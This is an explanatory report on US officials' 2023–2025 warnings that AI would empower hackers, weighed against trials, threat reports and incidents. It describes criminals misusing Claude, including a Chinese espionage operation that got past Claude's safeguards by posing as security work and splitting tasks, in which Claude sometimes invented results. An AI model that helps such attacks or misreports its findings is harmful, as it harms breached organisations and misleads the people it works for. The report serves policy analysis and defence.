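# US security officials' warnings, 2023–2025, that AI will empower hackers and criminals

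## The officials, their agencies and the warnings in outline

Between 2023 and 2025, four US officials publicly warned that artificial intelligence would help hackers and criminals. They were Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA), Jen Easterly of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Christopher Wray of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI. They spoke about generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, and above all about ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set policy on a related but different concern.

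Treating the four officials' warnings as one obscures important differences. A petty fraudster, a foreign spy service and a terrorist gain different things from a chatbot, and the officials spoke from different vantage points.

### Who they were and what they could see

Joyce ran the Cybersecurity Directorate of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. The directorate's job, according to NSA's *National Security Agency Announces Dave Luber as Director of Cybersecurity* (2024), is to "prevent and eradicate cyber threats" to the Defense Department, national security systems and the companies that supply the military. Joyce took the post in early 2021 and left it on 31 March 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Announces Retirement of Cybersecurity Director Rob Joyce*. In that post he saw hackers abroad, and ordinary criminals mainly where they overlapped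 with governments. In CSIS's *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA’s Rob Joyce*, a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he described "reaching into adversary space" for tools and methods, and trading analysis with about 300 companies. He said some state hackers use the same tools for crime at night. Asked how the mix divided between states, proxies and private criminals, he said he could not give a number.

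CISA is a civilian agency that helps defend the networks of federal civilian departments and of critical infrastructure such as pipelines and hospitals. Private firms run most of this infrastructure. Easterly became CISA's director in July 2021, and SC Media's *CISA Director Jen Easterly will step down Jan. 20, security community reacts* reported that she would leave on 20 January 2025, the day the administration changed. In her final interview, quoted in Schneier on Security's *CISA Under Trump* (2025), Easterly said she was proudest of two schemes for warning organisations before ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) did damage. Because CISA sees crime from the victim's side, it depends on victims to tell it about attacks. In National Press Foundation's *CISA Chief* (2023), Easterly welcomed a new law requiring private companies to report significant attacks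 within 72 hours, and said that people had been seeking mandatory reporting for probably more than a decade.

Wray directed the FBI, which investigates crime and foreign spying inside the United States, from August 2017 to January 2025. Of the four officials, he had the best view of everyday fraud and extortion. In a speech reported by Infosecurity Magazine, he placed the bureau "at the center of a cyber ecosystem", with CISA and private companies on the defensive side and the NSA and CIA on the offensive side. His agents, too, relied on victims to contact them, and in the same speech he asked more companies to do so.

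Buchanan worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, and as special adviser for AI he coordinated the Biden administration's actions on the technology, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. The job did not involve collecting intelligence or investigating crimes. He had written books on hacking between states, but in an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said he had never worked in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. By then he was teaching at Johns Hopkins University. He also disclosed that he advised the AI company Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity firms.

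### The terms they used

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords, money or access. For example, a receptionist at a dental practice gets an email that seems to come from a supplier, follows the link and types in a password, which a thief now has. The thief may instead attack the practice's booking software. A software flaw that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability, and the code or method that uses it is an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to anyone who could fix it, named for the zero days the software's maker has had to repair it.

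Now suppose the thief asks a chatbot to write the email. Uplift is how much better the thief does with AI than with other available tools, such as a search engine, a template from an earlier scam or a friend with good English. If the thief would have fooled the receptionist anyway, AI played a part in the crime but provided no uplift. The uplift is large for a thief who could never have written a passable email. AI has lowered that thief's barrier to entry, meaning the skill, time and money a person needs to commit a given crime.

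### The main statements

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Who stood to gain | In office? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2023 | Easterly | Atlantic Council panel, Washington | Terrorists, cybercriminals, hostile states | Yes |
| 11 April 2023 | Joyce | Talk at CSIS, Washington | Hackers who use AI, including foreigners writing in English | Yes |
| 5 May 2023 | Easterly | Vanderbilt University summit, Nashville | Terrorists and criminals | Yes |
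| 18 September 2023 | Wray | mWISE security conference, Washington | Criminals and hostile governments | Yes |
| 9 January 2024 | Joyce | Fordham University conference, New York | Less capable hackers; in the near term, defenders | Yes |
| 9 January 2024 | Wray | The same conference | Less skilled criminals and foreign actors; soon, experts | Yes |
| 29 February 2024 | Wray | Intelligence and National Security Alliance event | Foreign propagandists of all skill levels; the best hackers | Yes |
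| Late 2025 | Buchanan | ChinaTalk interview | Hackers, including those working for states; later, perhaps, defenders | No, he had left |

### Easterly's warnings of April and May 2023

Easterly's two speeches were the broadest of the warnings, and hacking was only a part of them. She gave the first on 6 April 2023, on an Atlantic Council panel about the government's new cybersecurity strategy. The Record's *CISA director* reported that she called tools like ChatGPT "the biggest issue that we're going to deal with this century" and compared AI with nuclear weapons. She said governments controlled those weapons and had a disincentive to use them. She described AI as the most powerful technology of the century and "maybe" its most powerful weapon. She said the country lacked the legal and regulatory regimes to introduce it safely and needed them "in the very near term".

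Easterly had made the comparison to a group of journalists three days earlier, and the National Press Foundation's account of that version makes her reasoning clearer. Governments built nuclear weapons and had an incentive to keep them safe, she argued, while companies were building AI, and their incentives were profit and competition. The comparison is mainly about who holds a dangerous thing and what restrains them. It is a little loose as history, because the United States did use nuclear weapons in 1945, when no other country could retaliate with its own, and the disincentive Easterly had in mind grew out of the later standoff between armed states. That arguably helps her case, since nothing like that standoff restrains a fraudster with a chatbot. The comparison can't establish how much harm the fraudster could do.

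At the Atlantic Council, she also drew on more recent technologies. She said the internet's "original sin" was that its builders had not designed it for security, so a multibillion-dollar industry had to add it afterwards. Social media, she said, had likewise spread before anyone looked hard at the consequences, and was now damaging children's mental health. She said the country was "hurtling forward" again with AI, and doubted that anyone was thinking enough about how terrorists, cybercriminals or adversary states might use it. She was looking for ways CISA could put "certain controls" on the technology's spread.

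A month later she gave the opening keynote on the second day of a conference on modern conflict (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt hosts Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats*, 2023). CyberScoop's *Top US cyber official warns AI may be the 'most powerful weapon'* reports that she asked the audience to imagine a near future in which terrorists and criminals could get how-to guides and "auto-generated shopping lists" for making cyber, chemical and biological weapons, and said this was not even the worst case. She said one person would use AI to plan an extravagant dinner party and another would use it to plan a cyberattack or a terror attack.

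She argued that technology companies had put speed before security for decades. She thought the consequences so far had been "pretty steep but not existential", but that AI was different. National Law Review's *CISA Director Urges Regulation of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), drawing on Reuters, reports a similar argument that people had failed to identify the risks of earlier technologies before they spread, leaving policymakers and defenders scrambling. She called for "smart use of regulation", which she thought compatible with innovation, though the phrase is vague. VOA reported that at a later event she urged AI companies to regulate themselves while the government was still working on a framework, which suggests that she did not expect the rules to arrive quickly.

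In the Vanderbilt speech, Easterly also predicted that OpenAI would release GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4, shortly before the 2024 election. OpenAI released it in August 2025, nine months after the election. The wrong date doesn't undermine her general point about speed, but it is a reminder that she was mostly describing what could happen.

### What the officials offered as evidence

Joyce began with forecasts too. In a CSIS talk that Federal Times' *AI tools like ChatGPT likely to empower hacks, NSA cyber boss warns* (2023) dates to 11 April 2023, he said that AI "will make the hackers that use AI much more effective". At the RSA security conference that spring he called the technology game-changing but said "I won't say it's delivered yet", a remark that Risk and Resilience Hub takes from WIRED. By January 2024 he was describing things his agency had noticed. Fordham University's *Hackers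 use AI to improve English, says NSA official* quotes him on better-written phishing emails and on less capable people using AI to guide the technical side of a hack, which he said "we're starting to see". Science of Security Virtual Organization's *NSA Official Warns of Hackers Using AI to Perfect Their English*, a summary of an NBC News report, likewise reports that both criminals and foreign intelligence hackers were already using chatbots. These claims of observation deserve more weight than the forecasts, even though they come without a named group, a described case or a count.

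Wray had earlier told the mWISE conference, on 18 September 2023, that "criminals and hostile foreign governments are already exploiting that technology". He said that AI could make it easier to produce malicious code and deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) and could give attackers more powerful and "scalable" capabilities. He made these claims "without sharing specifics", according to VOA's *FBI Echoes Warning on Danger of Artificial Intelligence*.

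His bureau had given a little more detail in late July. A senior FBI official, whom Fox News does not name, told reporters on a call that AI had "significantly reduced some technical barriers" for people who wanted to write malicious code. The official's one example was fraudulent websites, full of engaging AI-generated posts, that infected visitors with malware (malicious software). Some had more than a million followers. The official knew of no prosecutions, though the bureau was investigating. The example does not quite support the claim, because it shows AI being used to deceive visitors. Nothing in the description shows that AI wrote the malware or that the people behind the sites lacked technical skill.

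In January 2024, Wray mentioned more convincing phishing emails, fake kidnappings and people trying to hide their searches for bomb-making instructions, according to The Record's *FBI Director*. These are again general types of case, without details of specific incidents.

Buchanan, by contrast, relied on public reports from AI companies. One was from Anthropic, and after describing it he mentioned his work for the company and said he had played no part in the report.

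The lack of detail in the officials' warnings is only weak evidence against them. An agency that described a hacker's conversations with a chatbot would be telling the hacker that it could read them. Joyce said at CSIS that "what we know is not nearly as secret as how we know it." But if the facts themselves can often be released, and Joyce's directorate made a point of releasing them to industry, then officials could have given the public a rough number or a disguised case more often than they did.

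A listener can reasonably infer from "we're starting to see" that somebody in the agency had seen something, because an experienced official would be foolish to say it without evidence when colleagues would know better. The phrase doesn't establish how common the activity was, how much damage it did or whether AI made the difference. Interception can show that a criminal used a chatbot, but it rarely shows what the same criminal would have managed without one. Victims usually can't tell either, because they don't know whether a person or an AI wrote the email that fooled them.

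The four officials are not four independent sources. Joyce said that NSA intelligence flows to CISA and that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issue warnings jointly. Some of the warnings also repeated earlier ones. In Washington AI Network (2024), a podcast recorded at FBI headquarters, Wray's chief of staff, Jonathan Lenzner, introduced the point that AI makes inexperienced criminals more capable as something the director "often says".

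The officials also wanted things from their audiences. Easterly wanted regulation, Wray wanted companies to call the FBI, and Joyce used his CSIS appearance to argue for renewing a surveillance power. These aims don't make the officials wrong, but they do make it more informative when the officials played the danger down. Joyce did so several times. He said in 2023 that AI would not replace hackers in the near term, and in 2024 that it favoured the defence for the time being.

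### Three claims to keep apart

The statements in the table contain three different claims about hacking and fraud, and each needs its own evidence.

One warning is that AI helps less skilled criminals carry out hacks or frauds that they could not do, or not do well, without help. In a January 2024 interview that WCBE (2024) broadcast, Wray said AI was taking "JV" (junior varsity, or second-team) actors and making them varsity. Testing this claim requires finding people who are doing what they previously could not.

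Another warning is that AI makes skilled hackers better. Wray told the same interviewer that he worried more about this, and that the day it would happen was "coming fast". He raised it again on 29 February 2024, when he spoke of sophisticated hackers becoming "even more elite". Defense One's *FBI* (2024) quotes the remark, and PBS News' *The U.S. is bracing for complex threats to 2024 elections* (2024) confirms the date. The evidence for this warning would be experts, rather than newcomers, working faster or reaching targets they previously could not.

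The last claim is that AI finds and exploits flaws by itself, with people doing little beyond choosing the target. In April 2023 Joyce rejected this for the year ahead, saying that nobody could give ChatGPT a piece of software and have it find all the zero-days. By late 2025 Buchanan thought the first signs had appeared. Proof of the first claim doesn't prove this one, because a chatbot that writes flawless English for a fraudster may be useless at finding flaws in software. But if this one is true, it is relevant to both of the others, because a machine that can do an expert's work can also do it for a beginner.

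## How AI helps less skilled criminals deceive and hack

The officials warned that AI would help criminals who can't write a convincing email in English, and others who can't write or run the code that a hack requires. The evidence differs for the two groups, partly because a fraudster with poor English may be an excellent programmer.

### Better English

Clumsy English used to be one of the easier ways to spot a phishing email. When the interviewer at CSIS suggested in April 2023 that tools like ChatGPT would produce better phishing messages, Joyce said he "absolutely" believed it. He said he expected foreign hackers to use the technology to write the first email, carry on the conversation that follows and invent the back story of a false identity.

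In his previous answer, he had said that with a little research and perhaps several tries, somebody could write an email that would get even him, the head of cybersecurity at the NSA, to click on a bad link. Good phishing was therefore possible without AI, but it took patience to research the victim and good enough English to use the findings. A chatbot makes both the research and the writing easier.

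By January 2024, Joyce was listing better English among the first things criminals were getting from AI, according to Fordham Now. Reuters' *AI advances risk facilitating cyber crime, top US officials say* reports warnings from two federal prosecutors at the same conference. Damian Williams, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said AI could help people who don't speak English write believable scam messages. Breon Peace, the US Attorney in Brooklyn, said criminals could use fabricated images and videos to fool the software banks use to check new customers' identities, and so open accounts "at scale" for laundering money. Both prosecutors were talking about what AI could do, not about cases they had brought.

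Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested the phishing claim in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 participants into four groups, sent each group a different type of phishing email, and counted how many people clicked on a link. Of those who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts and also 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. When a person helped the AI, 56% clicked.

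Using AI would save an expert time but bring hardly any more clicks. Someone who would otherwise have sent the generic email would get more than four times as many clicks by using AI. This fits the officials' claim, though a hundred people split into four groups is a small sample. The AI emails were also personal as well as fluent, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the fluent English.

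Joyce had seen something similar outside the laboratory. In April 2025 he told Jessica Lyons of The Register about a campaign in which every email was different. Filters that look for features shared by many messages miss a campaign like that. Craig Rowland, who runs the security company Sandfly, described fake invoices that came with an invented email thread. Joyce was by then an adviser to Sandfly, which sells tools for detecting intruders, so both men had a business interest in the subject.

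### What the complaint figures can't show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports from victims of online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau labelled 22,364 of those complaints, about 2%, "AI related". They accounted for $893 million, about 4% of the losses. This was the first annual report to include AI, so there is no trend yet (iTnews, *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*).

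The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. The difference may reflect the type of fraud involved, rather than AI making fraud more lucrative. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and investment scams overall, including those with no mention of AI, cost victims about $118,000 each on average.

The FBI thinks the count may be too low, but it could also be too high, because victims usually can't tell whether AI was involved and may blame it for the work of a skilled human liar. Even when victims are right that AI was used, the count doesn't show whether it made the criminal more capable.

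Total losses are also a poor guide to AI's effect. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that period. They then took three more years to double again. Online fraud was growing well before criminals had chatbots, and whatever drove that growth may still be driving it.

Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of them and force trafficked people to do the work. These groups already have people to write their messages. AI might let them use fewer workers, but that would not make it easier for less skilled criminals to start running such scams.

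### How much technical help did the officials claim?

Officials' early claims about AI and hacking were modest. On the July 2023 call with reporters, the unnamed FBI official said that AI was letting people with "limited experience or technical expertise" write malicious code and carry out "low-level cyber activities". The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks* also quotes the official conceding that AI was "still imperfect at generating code".

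Six months later at Fordham, Joyce said that less capable people were using AI to guide their hacking and "make them better at the technical aspect of a hack", according to Fordham Now. Reuters' paraphrase was that they were using AI to guide operations they could not otherwise have carried out. That is a much stronger claim, because people who get better at something could already do it to some extent. The quotation is a more reliable guide to what Joyce meant.

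James Smith, who ran the FBI's New York office, made a stronger claim than either version. He told the conference that the bureau was already seeing more intrusions because AI had lowered the technical barriers. To support that claim, the FBI would need a count of intrusions and a way to tell which ones AI had made possible, but Reuters reports neither.

KNKX's *How the U.S.'s top intelligence agencies are thinking about AI* transcribes Wray's remark at Fordham about AI turning JV criminals into varsity ones, which was where he thought it was most dangerous at the time. Seven weeks later, in a February speech that Defense One covered, he described a smaller improvement, saying that AI was turning "mediocre bad guys" into intermediate ones. Two figures of speech don't establish that the intelligence assessment had changed, but they imply different outcomes. Novices who reach varsity level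 should be breaking into well-defended networks, while those who become intermediate should be breaking into badly defended ones more often.

Easterly's version was closer to the second. In May 2024 she said that AI would make less sophisticated people "actually better at doing some of the bad things that they want to do". Axios' headline, *AI makes it easier for anyone to become a cybercriminal*, is stronger than that quotation. She also thought the best defence was probably still patching software and using secure passwords, whether or not attackers used AI. This suggests she did not expect beginners to start defeating good security.

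In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre grouped attackers by skill and judged how much AI would help each group. It expected the least skilled to gain the most in phishing, though from a low base, and more advanced uses to remain limited to attackers with expertise and resources. In its 2025 assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, the centre still expected advanced attacks to need skilled people.

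The security company Sophos read four criminal forums for *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (2023) and found a lot of scepticism about AI, and much less discussion of it than of cryptocurrency. Forum talk is an imperfect measure of use, since criminals with an effective method have reason to keep quiet about it.

In April 2025 Joyce, by then retired, seemed to back away from his own warning. "I don't worry about the big red easy button", he told Lyons, meaning one that would let a "script kiddie that knows nothing" attack. (A script kiddie runs other people's hacking tools without understanding them.) He expected good attackers to gain, since they could automate their work and do more of it.

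Joyce's 2025 remark narrows what he said at Fordham in 2024 but does not strictly contradict it. In 2024 he was talking about people with some ability who used AI as a guide, and in 2025 he was talking about people with no ability who wanted AI to do everything. Both remarks can be true if AI helps the first group but not the second. On Joyce's view, then, the "less capable people" he mentioned in 2024 do not include complete beginners.

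### Trials with novices

The UK's AI Security Institute paid the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps novices carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of them could use leading chatbots. All attempted the same three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps from beginning to end.

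The chatbots' effects on whether participants completed a whole attack were generally too small to distinguish from chance. Very few participants finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this result was also not statistically significant.

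This result doesn't show that AI gave no uplift. A trial of 157 people spread over several skill levels can easily miss a moderate effect, and an 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real. AI helped novices most with the first questions in an attack chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and a reason to keep going. That help falls some way short of turning novices into skilled hackers.

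A smaller study found a clearer benefit. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks, using either AI-written code or the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better in seven of the eight tasks. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers treated each task as a separate small experiment and combined the results. They attributed this to having only eight tasks.

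The weaker participants gained most, closing on average 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this improvement may be chance, because people who do unusually badly at first tend to do better next time whatever tools they have. Still, both studies suggest that AI helps less skilled people more, as the officials warned. Neither study supports the idea that a 2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent hacker.

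### Cases outside the laboratory

Real criminals have more time than volunteers, and they choose easier targets. The best-documented case is in Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). It describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls, which control what gets into a network, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The intruders used at least two commercial AI services at every stage, from planning to writing their tools. Amazon rates their own skill as low to medium.

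The attackers found devices with login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second identity check, so they got in without exploiting any flaws in the firewalls. They then got deep into several organisations' networks and went after the backups, which is often a preparation for ransomware. But they largely failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. When a plan from the AI didn't fit what they found, they couldn't fix it and moved on to an easier target.

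Amazon knows this because the intruders left their plans and notes on a server that anyone could read, a mistake that suggests limited skill. The notes are unusually good evidence because they record failures as well as successes. They also show which of Wray's metaphors fits this group better. The intruders were mediocre criminals who did intermediate work on a scale that Amazon thinks would once have required a larger and more skilled team.

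Anthropic can see what criminals ask its Claude models to do. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a UK-based seller who offered ransomware packages on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The software was capable, but as far as Anthropic could tell, the seller could not build or fix its more complicated parts without Claude.

However, Anthropic gives no figures for sales or victims, so the harm is unknown. Criminals were also buying ready-made ransomware long before chatbots existed, so although AI made it easier for this seller to enter the market, the buyers could already have gone to another seller.

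The same report covers North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western companies and earn money for the regime. They relied on Claude to write code and polite emails to colleagues. Anthropic concludes that they could not do the jobs unaided. This is plausible, but heavy use doesn't prove inability, since many competent programmers ask chatbots for things they could do themselves.

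In a third case in the report, one criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The criminal gave Claude a set of preferred methods, and Anthropic stresses that one person did the work of a team. The case is therefore a poor example of AI empowering amateurs, though it is often cited as one.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account by how much risk Claude's help created. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. More people of low and medium skill were also using Claude during break-ins, not only to prepare for them.

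That is consistent with the officials' warnings, but Anthropic devised the score itself, and the accounts are not a random sample because the company picked those it knew enough about to classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Live break-ins also remained uncommon. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, while 574 used it to develop tools and other resources.

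### The easy button

All the human trials tested AI as an assistant, with a person reading its advice and acting on it. By the spring of 2026, people could also use AI as an agent that runs commands itself, looks at the results and decides what to do next. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the RAND trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available programming agent.

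The AI solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Its instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and the researchers did little except step in when a process got stuck. Human participants had been given up to eight hours with the chatbots available in August 2025, and almost none finished the harder challenges.

This is very close to the button that Joyce had said about a year earlier he didn't worry about. The most natural reading of the two RAND studies is that novices were holding the AI back. The agent removes this bottleneck because a beginner no longer has to understand each suggestion, type it in and work out what went wrong.

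This still differs from a real attack. It was run by researchers, not novices, and Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installing Claude Code may still put some people off. More importantly, nobody was defending the systems, whereas in the Amazon case patched software and closed ports were enough to send the firewall intruders elsewhere.

The agents are less successful on larger simulated networks, but they are improving. The UK's AISI, which commissioned the RAND trial, built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to overcome. With the same amount of computing, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. The best single run reached 22. Giving a model ten times as much computing improved its results by up to 59%. Buying more computing takes money but no skill, so criminals' lack of skill is less of a safeguard.

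For now, the companies that sell the best models can refuse to help. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to try at least three more times. Anthropic banned the ransomware seller. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that these safeguards won't work for long, because people can run smaller open models on their own computers without refusals and share them as script kiddies share hacking tools. The essay also says that several of these models working together already equal the leading ones. That is a strong claim, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because open models only have to reach a fixed target, what Claude Code could do in April 2026.

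## How AI helps skilled hackers and defenders

Skilled hackers can already do what the novices in the RAND trial struggled with, so they have less to learn from AI. It can still save them time, and it may eventually allow attacks that even experts could not manage alone. In the February 2024 speech that Defense One covered, Wray said sophisticated hackers were already using AI "to increase the speed and scale of their efforts" and would "very soon" also use it to become better hackers. A month earlier, he had told an interviewer that this worried him more than amateurs catching up.

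Wray was thinking mainly of China. In January, according to The Record, he said Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff 50 to 1 even if the bureau worked only on China. A force that large gains a lot from working faster, even if no individual hacker becomes more skilled. Wray gave no example of hackers who had become more elite, and his prediction of "very soon" is hard to check because it sets no date.

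### The steps of an attack

In 2016 Joyce, then head of the NSA's elite hacking unit, gave a talk on how such a unit works. In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Mythos and National Power*, Buchanan recalls basing a paper on that talk and concluding that AI could, in theory, help at every step of a hacking operation. The other guest, former Pentagon cyber official Michael Sulmeyer, lists the steps as reconnaissance, getting in, staying in, moving through the network and producing an effect, such as stealing files.

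Reconnaissance means finding out which of the target's machines face the internet, what software they run and who has useful access. It is tedious, so people don't do it thoroughly. In September 2025, Joyce said that an AI agent called XBOW "jiggles every doorknob, everywhere, constantly", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Hackers often need to find a flaw in a system to break into it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the people who can find flaws are among the most important at an intelligence agency, and that they don't find many in a year. Programs were searching for flaws before chatbots existed. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) describes a 2014 program called Mayhem that found nearly 14,000 flaws in a version of Linux, 250 of them new. But Mayhem needed a dedicated team and a specialised supercomputer.

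An attacker can do little with a flaw until someone writes an exploit for it. According to Healey, Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced eight different exploits from known flaws within a few hours, for well under $20,000. These exploits are valuable because many organisations have not installed the fix.

Once inside, the intruder collects passwords, looks for more important machines and tries not to set off alarms. Few of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude to move between machines, but those that did had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts.

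AI can get a beginner past a step that would otherwise have ended the attack. An expert could have completed that step anyway, but AI saves the expert hours, which matters because the defender may fix the flaw first. An expert can also tell when the AI is wrong. The firewall intruders Amazon described could not, and they gave up when the AI's plans failed.

Skill alone doesn't determine who gets the most from AI. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an account holder's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. The highest-scoring group, which was spying for China, used no more hacking techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model work as an agent through most of the attack. Building that software takes expertise, but less skilled hackers may be able to copy it.

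### Joyce's changing forecasts

Joyce made the most testable forecasts of the four officials, and he revised them in public. In April 2023 he said that AI would not find all the zero-days in a program within a year, but that he expected it to "optimize the workflow" of hackers, according to the CSIS transcript. He was right that AI would not find them all, though that was a fairly safe forecast. Buchanan assumes that even Mythos misses some flaws.

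Joyce made a bolder prediction at the RSA Conference that month. He told the audience to "buckle up" and said that within a year there would be "a bunch of examples" of attackers using AI successfully. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that he expected attackers to use AI to rewrite malicious code so that defenders would not recognise it.

The forecast was right about the direction, but its timing is hard to judge. By early 2024 officials were describing better phishing in general terms, but the best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking date from 2025 and 2026. The prediction about disguising code now looks accurate. Nearly 65% of the accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues used Claude to hide or disguise files and information, although those accounts date from two years after the forecast.

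In late 2024, after retiring, Joyce was still playing down automated hacking. He said in The Cipher Brief's *Former NSA Director of Cybersecurity on Transformative Power of AI* (2024) that AI was "not capable of finding zero-day vulnerabilities". Taken literally, this was too strong, since Mayhem had found new flaws ten years earlier, but he presumably meant the kind of AI behind chatbots.

By April 2025 he had changed his mind. He told Lyons that a year earlier he had been telling people not to worry about a "zero-day AI armageddon", but he now expected AI to become good at finding bugs in 2025 and to be writing exploits in 2025 or 2026. He pointed to how well the leading models wrote code. In a hacking contest that month, the best AI team solved 19 of 20 challenges and finished 20th out of 403 teams.

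Both predictions came true on time. In June 2025 XBOW reached the top of the leaderboard at HackerOne, a website where hackers earn reputation by reporting flaws. The ranking somewhat overstates XBOW's skill, because it led mainly by submitting so many flaws, nearly 1,000. A security researcher quoted in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) called many of them fairly basic.

Mythos is much stronger evidence. It found flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers, including one that had been for 27 years in open-source code that experts considered secure. It also wrote exploits and completed a simulated network attack that Buchanan said would have taken a person ten hours. Mythos appeared about a year after Joyce's forecast, well within the time he had allowed.

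The Chinese operation, which Anthropic made public in November 2025, came between XBOW and Mythos. The hackers chose about 30 targets. They got around Claude's safeguards by presenting the operation as a security company's work and splitting it into tasks that looked innocent. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

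In March 2026, Joyce judged that the operation had worked, according to *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026), a summary on his own website. He was impressed that a machine can keep reading code until it finds a flaw. Maschmeyer stresses the same operation's failures and argues that the hackers would probably not have succeeded if they had needed one particular target.

Both readings are fair, because spies need a reliable method when they want one ministry's files, but not when any of 30 targets would do. But the failure rate doesn't show that AI made the hackers less effective, because nobody knows how many of the 30 a human team would have broken into.

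On 8 April 2026, about three years after his talk at CSIS, Joyce published a post titled "AI Vulnerability Discovery is Real, and it is Here!"

### What Buchanan warned about

Buchanan spoke mainly about states and the offence–defence balance (whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more). He said very little about novices.

In a March 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, while he was still in office, he talked about foreign spies stealing secrets from AI companies, and about disinformation and everyday fraud, for which he mentioned voice cloning. He did not discuss AI helping people to hack, but he was already interested in automated hacking. In 2023 he had pushed for the AI Cyber Challenge, a government contest to test whether AI could find and fix flaws in software.

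Buchanan's first detailed public comments came soon after he left. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein (2025) asked him whether "all kinds of bad actors" would soon have AI hackers. Buchanan replied that AI would make flaws easier to find and exploit, but would also help defenders write safer code and detect intruders. He worried most about old systems, such as power-grid computers that might be two decades old, and less about phones because their makers regularly send out security updates. He did not say which bad actors he meant. Earlier in the interview, he had said he would not want China to have powerful AI for cyber operations if the United States did not.

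He took the same approach in the ChinaTalk interview of late 2025, where he described finding flaws as part of national power. He mentioned script kiddies once, to explain that using an exploit is easier than discovering the flaw behind it. He thought AI could eventually produce a "defense-dominant world" because developers could find the flaws in their code before releasing it, but he expected a substantial transition first.

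Buchanan said little about criminals until after Mythos, and then only because the interviewer asked about ransomware. He said that enough groups with a tool like Mythos could do billions of dollars of damage. He also described from memory a case called Voidlink, in which he believed a few people, or perhaps just one, had used AI to write an entire ransomware operation. It would be misleading to count him among the officials who warned about amateurs between 2023 and 2025. He also advises the company that makes Mythos, which is a reason to discount his praise for it somewhat.

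### The case for the defence

At Fordham in January 2024, Joyce said that AI gave defenders the advantage in the near term, according to Fordham University. Shortly before he retired, he gave reporters the example of Chinese hackers who had entered American power, water and transport networks by logging in with employees' stolen passwords, which left little malware to detect. He said AI could help because it can learn what normal activity on a network looks like and pick out what is abnormal, according to The Cipher Brief's *How AI is Helping the U.S. Unravel China’s Dangerous Hacking Operation*.

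In 2023, Easterly called AI perhaps the century's most powerful weapon. By 2025, she argued in *The End of Cybersecurity*, published in Foreign Affairs, that it could also make the United States much less vulnerable. Much of the code behind critical infrastructure is decades old, and rewriting it has been too slow and expensive to make business sense, but AI could make the work affordable. She warned that the opportunity would not last, because America's adversaries wanted to use AI too.

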